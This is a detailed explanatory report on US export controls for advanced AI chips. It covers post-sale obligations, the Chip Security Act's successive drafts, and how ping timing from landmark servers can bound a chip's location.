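# What AI chip makers must do after a sale: tracking processors and handling customers whose owners are later restricted

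## How US export controls apply to AI chips before and after a sale

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software and technical knowledge go to particular countries or people. The United States has applied them to advanced AI processors since October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful ones to China. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain most American export controls. In the preamble to a later rule, BIS (2025) explained that it targeted these chips because they supply the processing power for AI that could help design weapons and speed up military decisions, and because they are extremely difficult to produce without American technology, software and tools.

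Exporters have traditionally dealt with these rules at the moment of sale. A company classified its product, looked up the destination, checked the customer's name against government lists, obtained a licence if it needed one, and shipped. With AI chips, problems can also arise after the sale, because the buyer can move them to another country or rent out their computing power over a network. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that after the US tightened its China controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, because data centers there served Chinese customers remotely and, probably, because some chips went on to China. Regulators therefore want to know where a chip is and who owns its user long after the sale.

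### One server, from design to data center

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, a Taiwanese manufacturer builds it into a server, and a distributor in Singapore sells the server to a data center in Malaysia. The EAR classify each move as an export if the item leaves the United States, a reexport if it goes from one foreign country to another, or a transfer (in-country) if its end use or end user changes within one foreign country.

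| What happens | Legal name | Who makes the move |
|---|---|---|
| The designer sends its chip design to the foundry in Taiwan | Export (of technology) | Designer |
| The designer sells finished chips to the server maker, also in Taiwan | Transfer (in-country), if the end user or end use changes | Designer |
| The server maker ships the server to Singapore | Reexport | Server maker |
| The distributor ships it to Malaysia | Reexport | Distributor |
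| The data center sells it to another Malaysian company | Transfer (in-country) | Data center |
| The data center keeps it but turns it over to a restricted use | Transfer (in-country) | Data center |

In the last row, the data center may still need a licence even though nothing moves. The American designer does not appear in the table after the second row. Whoever makes the move must get any licence required, which is one reason chip makers have often known little about where their products end up. But they can still be liable for violations in the later rows, because BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, prohibits anyone from causing, aiding or permitting someone else's violation.

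The chips in this example are made in Taiwan, but US export controls still apply to them through the foreign-direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an AI chip made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software that the EAR already cover, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself the direct product of such American technology or software. One machine can be enough, and advanced foundries cannot do without American tools. The rule for AI chips once applied only to certain destinations and to companies from certain countries, but it now applies worldwide. BIS kept this scope in November 2026 while repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 plan for licensing AI chips across the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues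 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip also remains subject to the EAR when it is built into a foreign-made server, according to a National Law Review (2026) alert on the same interim final rule.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still apply to a chip after it is sold, whoever owns it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) extends the rules to all items of US origin "wherever located", and BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* does the same for items that foreign companies produce with American technology. An item subject to the EAR doesn't always need a licence to be moved. That depends on what it is, where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it.

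### Covered chips and total processing performance

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered entries. Entry 3A090 describes advanced processors and entry 4A090 the computers that contain them; a covered chip, here, is a processor or server under either one. What puts a chip into 3A090 is mostly its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates from the manufacturer's own claims:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

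US export controls rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is 2 × the trillions of multiply-accumulates a chip can perform each second × the bit length, or number of binary digits, of the numbers it processes. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length keeps a maker from changing the score simply by quoting a different format. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a figure that already includes the factor of 2, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reset the main threshold to 4,800, with a lower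 one for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

TPP adds up across chips, so a server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. National Law Review gives about 36,000 for one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and 2,592,000 for a rack of 72. The aggregate figure has become important because BIS now regulates computing power in bulk as well as individual shipments. It is a crude measure because it reflects only the hardware's peak performance, so an idle rack has the same TPP as one in constant use.

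### Control by destination, by end use and by end user

BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* lists five facts that determine a company's obligations: the item's classification, its destination, its end user, its end use, and conduct such as financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons project. Once an AI chip's classification is settled, most of the remaining work is establishing its destination, end user and end use.

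The simplest controls depend on destination. BIS requires a licence to send covered chips to countries it groups for national security, missile or arms embargo reasons. The arms embargo group, Country Group D:5, has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran. On November 19, 2026, BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, from which some preapproved companies are exempt. Before November 19, the two reexports in the table, to Singapore and then to Malaysia, generally needed no licence in practice if the customer was unobjectionable. Both now need one unless an exclusion or exception applies.

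According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the older BIS controls already covered sales to any company headquartered in China or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore needs a licence even for chips that will stay in Malaysia.

End-use controls depend on what the chip will be used for. The newest applies to data centers outside the United States that give companies from Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. End-user controls restrict particular parties. The best known is BIS's Entity List. Companies and people on it may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence, which BIS often refuses. For the chip-related entries, this requirement applies whether the listed party is the purchaser, a consignee along the way or the end user. A denial order goes further and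 can bar a named person from taking part in any export transaction.

A shipment can pass one of these tests and fail another, and some of the results can change over time. The country on a shipping document stays the same, but a customer can quickly change how it uses a server, and the customer's owner can change even if nothing happens to the server.

### Knowledge, red flags and liability without fault

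A company can break the EAR without meaning to. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) warns that unauthorised exports can be "strict liability" violations, for which BIS may seek a civil penalty without proving fault. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, caps that penalty at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a rack that sells for millions of dollars, the cap is twice the transaction value. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. Only wilful violations carry criminal penalties, which can be up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

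Other controls, especially those on end use, apply only to a supplier with "knowledge". BIS defines the term in Part 772 to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise, and infers such awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts.

Most of the practical work is looking for red flags, which BIS describes in its "Know Your Customer" guidance as abnormal circumstances suggesting an improper use, user or destination. Standard examples are a freight forwarder's address given as the final destination and a customer who turns down routine installation. The supplier then has to investigate, and if it cannot resolve the doubt, BIS expects it to ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. Some red flags are technical, such as one for foundries that covers any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory,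 whatever performance the customer claims for it. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the control threshold, so a foundry could have checked for that red flag and still have made a controlled chip.

Morrison Foerster explains that the new data center control depends on what the supplier knew at the time of the transaction. If the supplier asked sensible questions and received plausible lies, learning the truth a year later does not mean it had knowledge when it shipped, but it does have knowledge from then on.

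### What remains after delivery

Here, a "cleared transaction" is a sale that passed the supplier's screening or had any licence it needed. Fewer duties continue after such a sale than one might expect.

The supplier must keep its records, generally for five years, and the period starts again if the supplier learns of a later reexport or diversion (the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its export terms do not allow). If the sale had a licence, the supplier must also follow the licence conditions, and no exception excuses a breach. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a route for selling chips of the H200 class to China, sets conditions that include customer screening, third-party testing and a limit on volume. Many AI servers went to Southeast Asia in sales that needed no licence, so no licence conditions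 apply to them.

Under *Part 764* of the EAR, statements that a company makes to the government also remain in effect indefinitely. If a company told BIS in a licence application that a server would stay in Malaysia, and then receives information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to conclude otherwise, it must notify BIS in writing immediately. There is no general duty to report a diversion. Under the same part, a person who learns of someone else's violation "may" tell BIS but is not required to. A company has more reason to report its own violations, because BIS counts voluntary disclosure in its favour when setting a penalty and counts a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against it.

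BIS and other US officials visit some foreign recipients, before BIS decides on a licence or after delivery, to check whether the company is genuine and the goods are where they should be. If officials cannot establish that a recipient is genuine, BIS can put it on the Unverified List, which makes further sales to it harder. These end-use checks cover every kind of controlled product, and most deliveries involve no visit.

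General Prohibition Ten is the provision with the longest reach. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, move, store, use, lend, finance "or otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with that item. BIS's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* confirms that this also binds non-US third parties. No licence exception overrides the prohibition, but a company can ask BIS for permission to deal with an item after a violation is discovered.

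Suppose the designer learns that the Malaysian data center shipped its server to Shenzhen without a licence. Even if the original sale was lawful, the designer can no longer repair the machine or replace a failed processor in it. A bank that knows about the shipment cannot finance the machine, and a second buyer who knows cannot use it. The wording is less clear on whether "service" includes a routine software update, but a cautious lawyer would assume that it does. These rules give suppliers a reason not to track their chips, because tracking will sometimes reveal violations they would otherwise have missed, and each discovery restricts what they may do next. However, suppliers cannot safely avoid finding out, because wilful avoidance counts as knowledge.

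General Prohibition Ten also shows why location and ownership need different treatment. If a covered chip is found in a country for which it needed a licence and had none, someone has broken the law, and the prohibition applies to anyone who knows. But a Chinese group can buy a data center company, or BIS can add the company's parent to the Entity List, without any server moving or any rule being broken. The change affects whether the supplier may make the next delivery. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 set 50 percent as the share of a company that a listed party must own before the restriction passes down to it, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025.

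### Two meanings of "retroactive"

People in the industry call many of these rules retroactive, by which they mean one of two things. A rule that is retroactive in the strong sense makes past conduct unlawful, so a delivery that was legal in 2024 becomes a violation because of something the government did in 2026. A rule that is retroactive in the weak sense restricts only what the parties may do from now on. If BIS lists a customer today, the servers it received last year remain lawfully sold, but the replacement processors it ordered for next month may need a licence. That can be ruinous for a supplier with a long contract.

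Much of what suppliers complain about is only weakly retroactive, meaning that it limits what companies may do in the future without penalizing what they did before. This is mostly true of the November 2026 rule, even where it covers chips already in place. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as restricting how companies may use chips after export, and the obligations extend to whoever holds the chips, including companies outside the United States. A data center that legally received its servers years ago can need permission to put them to a new use. When the rule appeared, BIS gave qualifying shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

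The same rule also contains a claim that is retroactive in the strong sense, or close to it. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. BIS now maintains that those words always covered renting out the chips' computing power. On that reading the conduct was already unlawful, and BIS (2026) accordingly presented the rule as a way to stop the circumvention of "existing restrictions". For companies that relied on the earlier understanding, the effect is much the same as a retroactive change. They had some grounds for relying on it, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale adds that the agency had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed one. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions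 about past deployments "contestable".

The dispute matters in practice because General Prohibition Ten bars a supplier from servicing a machine it knows was supplied in violation of the EAR. If BIS is right about 2023, some chips that suppliers regarded as cleared reached their data centers in violation of those rules. Otherwise, suppliers can keep maintaining the machines and need to consider only their future dealings.

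## The Chip Security Act and the duty to verify where chips are

A chip maker that sells a server abroad without needing a licence has no general duty to find out where the server goes next. The Chip Security Act would change this by making the Commerce Department require some way of checking on exported AI chips. It is still a bill (H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate), but it will probably become law soon as part of the annual defence bill.

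### How the bill reached the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill on May 8, 2025. A week later, eight House members from both parties, led by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a House version. They were responding to reports that smugglers were taking controlled chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) both gave Commerce 180 days to act.

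The sponsors soon loosened it. A July 2025 House draft extended the deadline to a year and listed audits and company certifications as acceptable checks. In August, Huizenga prepared a similar text with the same deadline as an amendment to that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), but Congress passed the bill without it. Senator Elizabeth Warren later blamed lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the loss of that year's chip provisions (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The lobbying that reporters have described in most detail was against a different measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority.

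On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Congress Docket's *Various Measures*. The week before, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the effort new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. The committee's version gives Commerce a year to act. In June, Huizenga offered an updated and much longer text as an amendment to the new defence bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

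The House passed its defence bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two related bills on China, none of which the Trump administration had endorsed, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Maggie Eastland reported on December 4, 2026, that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include all three bills in the final package, with minimal changes. Her sources expected congressional leaders to release the package within days. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

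Huizenga's June text is the most detailed recent version, but the negotiators' final wording could differ. These are the June text's main differences from the original bill.

| Provision | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
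| Products | All chips and computers in the listed control entries | Only those designed or marketed for data centers |
| Reports to BIS | Mandatory for holders of a licence or other authorisation | Commerce may require them |
| Later, stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Waiver | None | Available on competitiveness and security grounds |

### Which chips and which companies

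Both texts start from the covered chips and servers in entries 3A090 and 4A090. They add several entries ending in ".z", which BIS uses for products that are as powerful as covered chips but controlled mainly for another reason, such as encryption. Cotton's bill has no exception for consumer products, so it could have applied to the most powerful gaming cards. The June 2026 text excludes products not "designed or marketed for use in a data center", along with ordinary central processors and network switches. Commerce would have to keep adjusting the definition so it stays this narrow.

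It is less clear which companies would have to act. The bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to write rules for everyone else. Under the June text, a foundry has no duty unless it also designs the chips, so the Taiwanese plant in the earlier example would be exempt. The designer, the server maker, the distributor and the Malaysian data center could all have duties, and Commerce would have to seek public comment on guidance about "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes it as a requirement on chip manufacturers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the committee's version, assumes that the duty would fall on exporters.

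Which company Commerce makes responsible for verifying a chip's location will matter a great deal to suppliers. A designer can write software that checks the location, but it often doesn't know who bought the server. The distributor knows the buyer but can't change the chip's software, and only the data center's operator can let an auditor in. If Commerce puts the whole duty on the designer, the designer will need contracts whose terms also bind companies further down the supply chain that it has never dealt with.

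Both texts let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered product. Cotton's bill lets it collect this information only from holders of a licence or other authorisation, while the June text extends this to anyone involved in a chip's "design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export, or licensed transfer". The Congressional Budget Office expects companies to have the information readily available and puts the cost of providing it below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a costly private-sector mandate. The estimate excludes the location checks because they are a condition of getting an export licence, which nobody has a right to, and so don't count as a mandate.

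The new requirement mostly doesn't cover chips already abroad. Both texts apply it when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred within a country, so a server that stays in the same Malaysian data center, with the same user and use, would need no new mechanism. It would need one if the owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect. Commerce's power to verify ownership and location, however, covers any product that "has been exported", which on its face includes servers sold years before the law. That would allow new checks on those servers without making the original sales illegal.

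### What counts as a chip security mechanism

Cotton's bill defines a chip security mechanism almost circularly, as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It requires the mechanism to "implement location verification" and products to be "outfitted" with it before they go abroad. Most readers took this to mean a tracking feature in the chip or its software.

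The June 2026 text keeps the definition and adds a list of what qualifies. The simplest item is "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination", which needs no change to the chip. The text doesn't specify how often these must happen or who should carry them out.

A company can also attest periodically that all its chips are accounted for, which suits American cloud companies that run their own data centers overseas. Commerce must first be satisfied that the company has "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the chips and of their operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft allowed only American companies and their subsidiaries to attest, and the June text adds any other entity that Commerce considers reliable. However, the secure-control condition still mentions only American companies, so it is unclear what a trusted Japanese operator, for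 example, would have to prove.

The signal-based option is "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server". A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the delay before the reply arrives gives the chip's maximum distance from that computer. Commerce may also accept any other mechanism or combination of mechanisms that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

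That last phrase narrows the bill. A destination of concern is a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce names. Cotton's bill required a mechanism to verify a chip's location, but the June text only requires it to reveal whether the chip has gone to one of these countries. If the Malaysian data center sent its server to Thailand without a required licence, it would break the EAR, but the mechanism wouldn't have to detect the move unless Commerce had named Thailand.

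It also would not have to detect a Chinese company using the server over a network while the machine stayed in Malaysia. Commerce's first study under the June text must look for ways to tell whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. BIS's November 2026 rule and the AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, address remote access.

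Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept attestations from an American cloud company in Japan but demand both audits and pings from a little-known operator in Malaysia. The techniques it requires must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law is enacted, so the first rule can't depend on technology nobody has developed yet.

### Reporting a missing chip

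Reporting someone else's diversion is generally voluntary today. Cotton's bill would have required anyone with a licence "or other authorization" to "promptly report" credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. The August 2025 draft kept a mandatory notification rule and gave Commerce a year to introduce it.

Under the June 2026 text, the final rule "may include a reporting requirement", so Commerce could leave it out. If Commerce includes one, it could produce far more reports than Cotton's version, because a company would have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, even without evidence that anything was wrong.

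Suppose the server in Malaysia stops responding to pings. Under Cotton's bill the supplier would have nothing to report, since a lack of response is not credible information that the server has moved. Under a rule based on the June text, the supplier would have a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism before it had to tell BIS. Data centers switch servers off for maintenance, block outside connections for security and retire broken machines, so many of these reports would concern chips that never left the building. If the reasonable time is a few days, BIS will receive mostly false alarms, and if it is several months, a smuggled server could be running in Shenzhen long before anyone hears of it.

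Even if Commerce adopts no reporting rule, a missed ping is probably a red flag under existing law. BIS could treat a supplier that ignored a series of missed pings as knowing about a diversion, which would trigger General Prohibition Ten.

### Studies, deadlines and the waiver

Cotton's bill put the requirement first and most of the study afterwards. The June 2026 text instead requires Commerce to first assess which mechanisms would work and what they would cost, in consultation with industry, security experts and the public. Commerce must then recommend a set of mechanisms that is "technically feasible, cost-effective, and ensures the technology leadership of the United States". Its rule has to be consistent with those recommendations, so the department has considerable control over how demanding the law is.

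If the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, the report would be due in mid-July 2027, a proposed rule in mid-September and the final rule by December 20, 2027. That would leave about three months for companies to comment and for Commerce to revise the proposal, which is quick for a rule that would affect every advanced AI chip sold abroad. Commerce would also have to explain in the proposal how the checks would work in countries whose privacy or data localisation laws restrict sending information overseas. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the committee's version would require ten more full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could run a reporting system but couldn't inspect many data centers, so companies or outside auditors would have to do most of the checking.

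Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would study possible improvements. It would have to assess how much they might slow chips down, whether they could create new security holes, and how much it would cost a smuggler to defeat them on a large scale. The cost estimate is particularly useful because a check works if beating it costs more than the smuggler stands to gain. For a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, that cost would have to be high.

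The reports should also recommend where the government could relax export controls for chips that carry these mechanisms. Cotton's bill already included the hope that better detection would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The prospect of looser controls is the bill's main attraction for suppliers, but neither text requires Commerce to loosen them.

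The June text also adds a waiver. Commerce may waive any requirement if it finds that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that its existing powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that the law doesn't cover. It must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver looks designed for a situation in which Chinese or other foreign chips compete seriously with Nvidia's, and a company that merely found the rules expensive would have trouble getting one.

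### Kill switches, geofencing and backdoors

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. Either would make a smuggled chip useless, while a location check would only reveal the smuggling. Cotton's bill didn't require them, but it told Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to require any mechanism from the study that the department found appropriate. The bill also called for a study of workload verification, which means checking what computations a chip is running. These provisions gave customers some reason to think that further controls would follow location checks.

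In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors, and in August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

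The June 2026 text drops both studies and adds a limit. Nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of the product, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

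Supporters can fairly call this an answer to the objection, but it is weaker than a ban. It is a rule for interpreting the Act, and it means only that the Act doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch. Another clause preserves all the department's other enforcement powers under export control law. If Commerce wanted to make geofencing a condition of a licence, it would have to rely on those powers, and the Act wouldn't stop it. Commerce would have more trouble using the Act itself for this purpose, because the mechanisms it describes are for detecting whether a chip has been diverted, which a kill switch doesn't do.

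A location check can create security problems even without a kill switch. The software that answers a ping runs on machines that hold customers' models and data, and someone who stole the keys that prove a chip's identity might be able to make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia. The June text tells Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity, but that instruction applies to the later, enhanced mechanisms. The study that explicitly covers new vulnerabilities isn't due until two years after enactment, a year after the first requirement. It would make more sense to finish the study before that requirement. In the meantime, customers who distrust the software would be better off with audits, if Commerce lets them choose.

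Beijing's objection matters less commercially than it did in 2025. Nvidia has told investors not to expect revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200 chips there, Eastland reports. It now needs to reassure customers in places like Malaysia and the Persian Gulf, who have the same reason as Chinese buyers to dislike a chip that a foreign government can switch off. An interpretive clause that Congress could later amend may not satisfy all of them.

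### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, objected that the proposed mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disputes this, citing what he says Nvidia told him privately. A sponsor's account of a private conversation is thin evidence on its own, but Nvidia's recent conduct supports him, because it is hard for a company to maintain that tracking is infeasible while requiring it of customers. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits.

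The association had a better case against the original bill, which required location verification on every covered product within 180 days. The June text gives Commerce twice as long and accepts in-person checks as an alternative. Companies have long counted their equipment, so the requirement as a whole can't be technically infeasible. But the bill calls for "reliable verification", and it is doubtful whether any of these methods is reliable when an operator is determined to falsify the results. Software that works well in a cooperative data center hasn't yet been shown to work under those conditions.

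Jensen Huang raised a different difficulty before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said the chips had gone astray "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". That complexity is a good reason not to rely on sales records, which become less informative with every resale. It is a much weaker argument against a signal-based check, because a chip that answers a ping can be roughly located however many companies have owned it. But a smuggler can keep a chip offline, and the supplier then has to go back through the same chain of customers to find out who had it last.

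### Audits that operators can prepare for

Audits best answer the feasibility objection, but they are also the easiest option to cheat. An operator who knows that auditors come every March could borrow servers from another site, delay a shipment to China until the auditors have gone, or fill racks with empty cases. The June text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, serial number checks or an auditor independent of the operator, so an "inventory" could be little more than a list that the operator's own staff compiled.

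According to Hendrix, Warren accused Huang at the December hearing of claiming to count every chip at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, while some of them were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Huang says Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is still investigating, so it is not yet established that an audit failed. Even an honest count shows only where the chips were on the day they were counted.

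Commerce could fix much of this in its rule. It could require audits at short notice, have auditors match serial numbers against the manufacturer's records, and use pings to cover the months between visits, since the bill allows combinations of mechanisms. It could also send its own officials under its separate power to verify location. But it could instead accept an annual inventory and still claim to have followed the law, because the only firm standard is that verification be "reliable". Suppliers with a choice would tend to prefer the cheapest method Commerce accepts, which for many would be the inventory.

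## How a chip's location can be checked by timing signals or by inspection

Between audits, the authorities tend to learn about smuggling from paperwork, long after the chips have gone. In October 2026 they arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore using false end-user documents. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over 5G networks, investigators reconstructed the route in this case and an earlier one from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

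Timing signals could reveal a problem sooner, because a computer can check a chip's location every day at very little cost. Inspections are slower and more expensive, but they can resolve doubts that remain after a timing check.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared ways to locate a chip and preferred timing the chip's replies, because this is harder to falsify. Timing is accurate only to somewhere between 10 and 1,000 km. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, GPS is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres, but it is easy to falsify and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data center. Cell towers and wifi routers can place a device to within 50 to 500 metres, but this usually means adding an antenna to the chip, and the networks are insecure.

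A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the reply takes. To use one for location, the verifier needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, and a chip with its own secret cryptographic key. Advanced AI chips already have such keys. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
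2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new and unpredictable each time, or someone could prepare the reply in advance. The conversion in the last step is:

distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

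The processing time is how long the chip takes to produce its signature. The verifier subtracts it because the signal isn't travelling then, and divides the remainder by two because the signal has to go there and back.

Delay can only make the chip look farther away. Indirect cable routes, busy routers, slow software and deliberate delay all make the reply later, which increases the chip's maximum possible distance. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little about where it is. This suits export controls quite well, because an operator hiding a chip's location needs a quick reply and can't get one by adding delay.

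The guarantee holds only if the verifier doesn't underestimate the signal's speed or overestimate the time the chip takes to sign. Most internet traffic goes through glass fibre, where light travels at about 200 km per millisecond, but some links send signals through the air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so only the higher figure gives a strict limit. The verifier should subtract no more than the chip's shortest possible signing time, or nothing if it doesn't know that time. Some geolocation systems assume typical internet speeds instead, which gives a smaller search area but loses the guarantee, since some connections are faster than typical.

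AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so Nvidia would only need to issue an update to their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia's own tool uses the same principle. In theory, an update could therefore reach chips that customers bought years ago, but the supplier will need the customer's agreement, because the customer has to install the update and let the messages through its network. IAPS stresses that its scheme lets owners prove roughly where their chips are and doesn't allow unilateral monitoring.

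### A chip approved for Johor

Johor is the Malaysian state just across the water from Singapore. Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data center in Johor Bahru, the state capital, and a landmark in central Singapore receives the chip's signed reply after 5 milliseconds. The verifier doesn't know the processing time, so it subtracts nothing:

- At fibre speed, the chip is at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km away.
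- At light speed, it is at most 300 × 5 / 2 = 750 km away.

The distances below are approximate, and each time is the shortest possible round trip for a signal that travels in a straight line.

| Place | Distance from Singapore | Shortest reply at fibre speed | Shortest reply at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Batam, Indonesia | 30 km | 0.3 ms | 0.2 ms |
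| Nearest part of Thailand | 550 km | 5.5 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Southern tip of Vietnam | 800 km | 8 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Hainan, the nearest Chinese province | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

A 5-millisecond reply rules out China by a wide margin. It also rules out Vietnam, Cambodia, Brunei and the Philippines, even if the signal travelled at light speed. Thailand is ruled out only if the signal went through fibre, because at light speed it could have come from up to 750 km away, which includes the country's southern tip. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia all remain possible. A faster reply wouldn't distinguish between them, because Batam in Indonesia is almost as close to the landmark as Johor Bahru in Malaysia.

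More landmarks can rule out some places but not others. Suppose a second one in Kuala Lumpur, about 290 km from Johor Bahru, gets its reply in 3.5 milliseconds. The chip must then be inside the circle around Singapore and also within 350 km of Kuala Lumpur if the signal travels at fibre speed, or 525 km at light speed. This excludes the Indonesian city of Jambi, on Sumatra, which the first ping had left possible, but not Batam, which lies inside both circles.

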